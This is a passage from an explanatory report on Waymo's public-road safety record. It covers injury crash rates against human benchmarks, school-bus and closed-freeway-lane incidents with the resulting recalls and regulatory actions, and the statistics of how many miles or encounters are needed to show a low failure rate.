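A planner may be able to avoid a crash that would be another driver's fault. In the roundabouts, Autoware had priority over cars that were about to enter, but it didn't respond to an aggressive driver until that car was already in its path, which led to several crashes. Liu and colleagues accept that Autoware was entitled to keep going but argue that it should have slowed for a driver who showed no sign of stopping. Their estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles includes such collisions, regardless of who had priority.

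## Waymo on public roads: average crash rates and recurring failures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is enough for researchers to count real crashes, whereas Liu and colleagues estimated Autoware's crashes in simulation. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, sometimes after Waymo had released a fix.

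### Crashes per mile

On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts its own crashes from reports that driverless-car companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The human rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a county.

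The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals assume the human crash rate is exact, which changes them little because that rate is based on billions of miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
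| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The benchmark is a more likely source of error, especially in the last row. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by nearly half to compensate. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. Some correction is fair because Waymo has to report injuries even when the police don't know about them, but Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That figure is the central estimate of avoided crashes, assuming at least one person injured per crash. Nearly 40% of it depends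 on the correction.

The reduction also varies with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Sideways between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. They also show the smallest reduction, possibly because the counts include crashes regardless of fault and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

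The human rate includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. This is the right comparison for measuring Waymo's effect on road safety today, but a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made part of that comparison using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars built between 2018 and 2021. Waymo's rates also aren't adjusted for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

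Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and anyone can recompute the results from the crash list Waymo publishes. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has praised this openness in a comment that Waymo displays on the page. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reports that some safety advocates question how the company presents its technology, but neither their criticism nor Zuby's praise is a check of the numbers.

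The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate result. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out incidents such as a car driving past a school bus while children are boarding, if the car hits nobody.

### Passing stopped school buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and wait until the bus turns these signals off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation on 17 October, describes how the car passed in front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and then along its left side. NHTSA had learned of only this case, from the media, but thought there had probably been others because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles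 a week.

The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six. Austin's district asked Waymo to stop driving during the usual times for school bus pickup and drop-off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

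Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. For software, a recall usually means an update. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. The software had long included features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.
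3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove on to get out of the way, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo found the cause in October and updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault but no collisions. The company said it believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

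The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the wrong answer came from a person, and the November update did not address that kind of error.

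### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall had solved the problem. According to the agency's filing, quoted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), "a majority" of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, which *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports.

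NHTSA's finding shows that the problem continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period after the update included roughly 38 weeks of school. If there were 20 incidents before the update and 25 after it, most would have come after the update, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by about 70%. The public version of the filing omits the total, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change.

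Waymo's reply is also weak evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a citation requires someone to record the violation and pursue it. The first incident that Waymo traced to the fault, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

This is all consistent with the crash statistics. If each of Austin's 19 violations had seriously injured a child, Waymo's count of crashes with serious injury or death would have risen from 3 to 22, still 62% below the 58 expected from human drivers. Like nuPlan's average over scenarios, an average crash rate can be good despite severe failures in one kind of situation.

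### Driving into closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents began in Phoenix in April 2026. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

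Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It said the cars were "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The update was meant to make cars better at recognising construction zones, give those zones more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it handles planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that enter one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and the whole fleet had the update four days later.

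Closed-lane incidents recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes one group of these incidents, in which three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 while trying to overtake police vehicles that were slowing all lanes of traffic.

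On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment present. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo answered that the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also paused freeway trips everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas.

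On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways, and Waymo was still working on a lasting fix at the end of November. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

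The 11 autumn incidents show that the June update didn't solve the problem. The update may have made such entries rarer, but confirming that would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered before and after it.

### What 271 million miles can prove

Serious injuries are common enough to compare after 271 million miles, but deaths are much rarer. To see how much driving they require, suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then

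P(no fatal crash) = e^(−r·n)

Take r to be 1.09 per 100 million miles, close to the death rate on American roads in the 2010s. If a fleet's true rate were that high or higher, it would have at most a 5% chance of driving this far without a fatal crash:

e^(−r·n) = 0.05

n = ln(20) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. With one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing a rate below half the human rate would take 550 million miles without a fatal crash.

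Waymo has driven just under 275 million miles, but we can't simply apply the formula to its record. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, so its three most serious crashes may include some, and it writes that it hasn't driven enough miles for a result on deaths alone. The human rate on surface streets in its five cities may also differ from 1.09.

Assuming a constant rate is also a problem because the software keeps changing. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that made them drive past school buses, so those miles were poor evidence of how the new release would behave around a school bus.

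### Counting closures instead of miles

For a rare situation, the number of encounters is more useful than the number of miles, and the same formula applies. If cars encounter N freeway closures and never enter one, the true failure rate per closure is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. After 100 closures without a mistake, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 closures. If a car met one closure every 50,000 freeway miles, a hypothetical figure, that would take 150 million freeway miles. Miles on city streets would not count toward that total. Waymo's filings on school buses and on the spring freeway incidents don't give the number of encounters, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate per encounter.

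Even a count of encounters can overstate the evidence, because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake. The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days. If the seven cars on 18 May met the same closure, they provided something closer to one test than seven. Had all seven handled it correctly, we would likewise have learned little about how they would handle the next closure. Testers therefore need many different closures, which simulation with importance sampling could supply if its traffic model includes realistic ones.

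Regulators also learn different things from crash rates and encounter rates. A passenger choosing between a Waymo car and a human driver mainly wants to know the total risk per mile. But a low crash rate on city streets doesn't show a road worker behind a row of cones how often a Waymo car drives through it.

### Which part of the system failed

Some of these incidents resemble benchmark failures, such as learned systems driving into construction sites in Fail2Drive, but the two are not directly equivalent. A nuPlan score measures a planner that receives almost perfect information about the scene, while Waymo's results come from a complete service, with sensors, detection software, maps, a planner, remote staff and managers who decide where the cars may drive.

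The incidents had different causes. The first school-bus fault came from predictions combined with a badly ranked priority, which is close to what the benchmarks test. In the January incident, the car stopped correctly and requested help, but a person gave it the wrong answer. For the spring freeway incidents, Waymo names both recognition and priorities without separating them, so the planner may have made a reasonable decision based on incorrect information about the road. In the collision at the manually directed intersection, the car may not have retained an instruction once the officer was out of view. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, involving cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed without stopping.

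Waymo's low crash rate is just as hard to attribute to one part of the service. It doesn't show that a published planner with a high Val14 score would be safe on the road, because the rest of Waymo's service may prevent many of the crashes its planner would otherwise cause. Waymo can also avoid situations its cars handle badly, as it did when it took them off freeways in November, whereas a planner in nuPlan has to drive every scene in the test.
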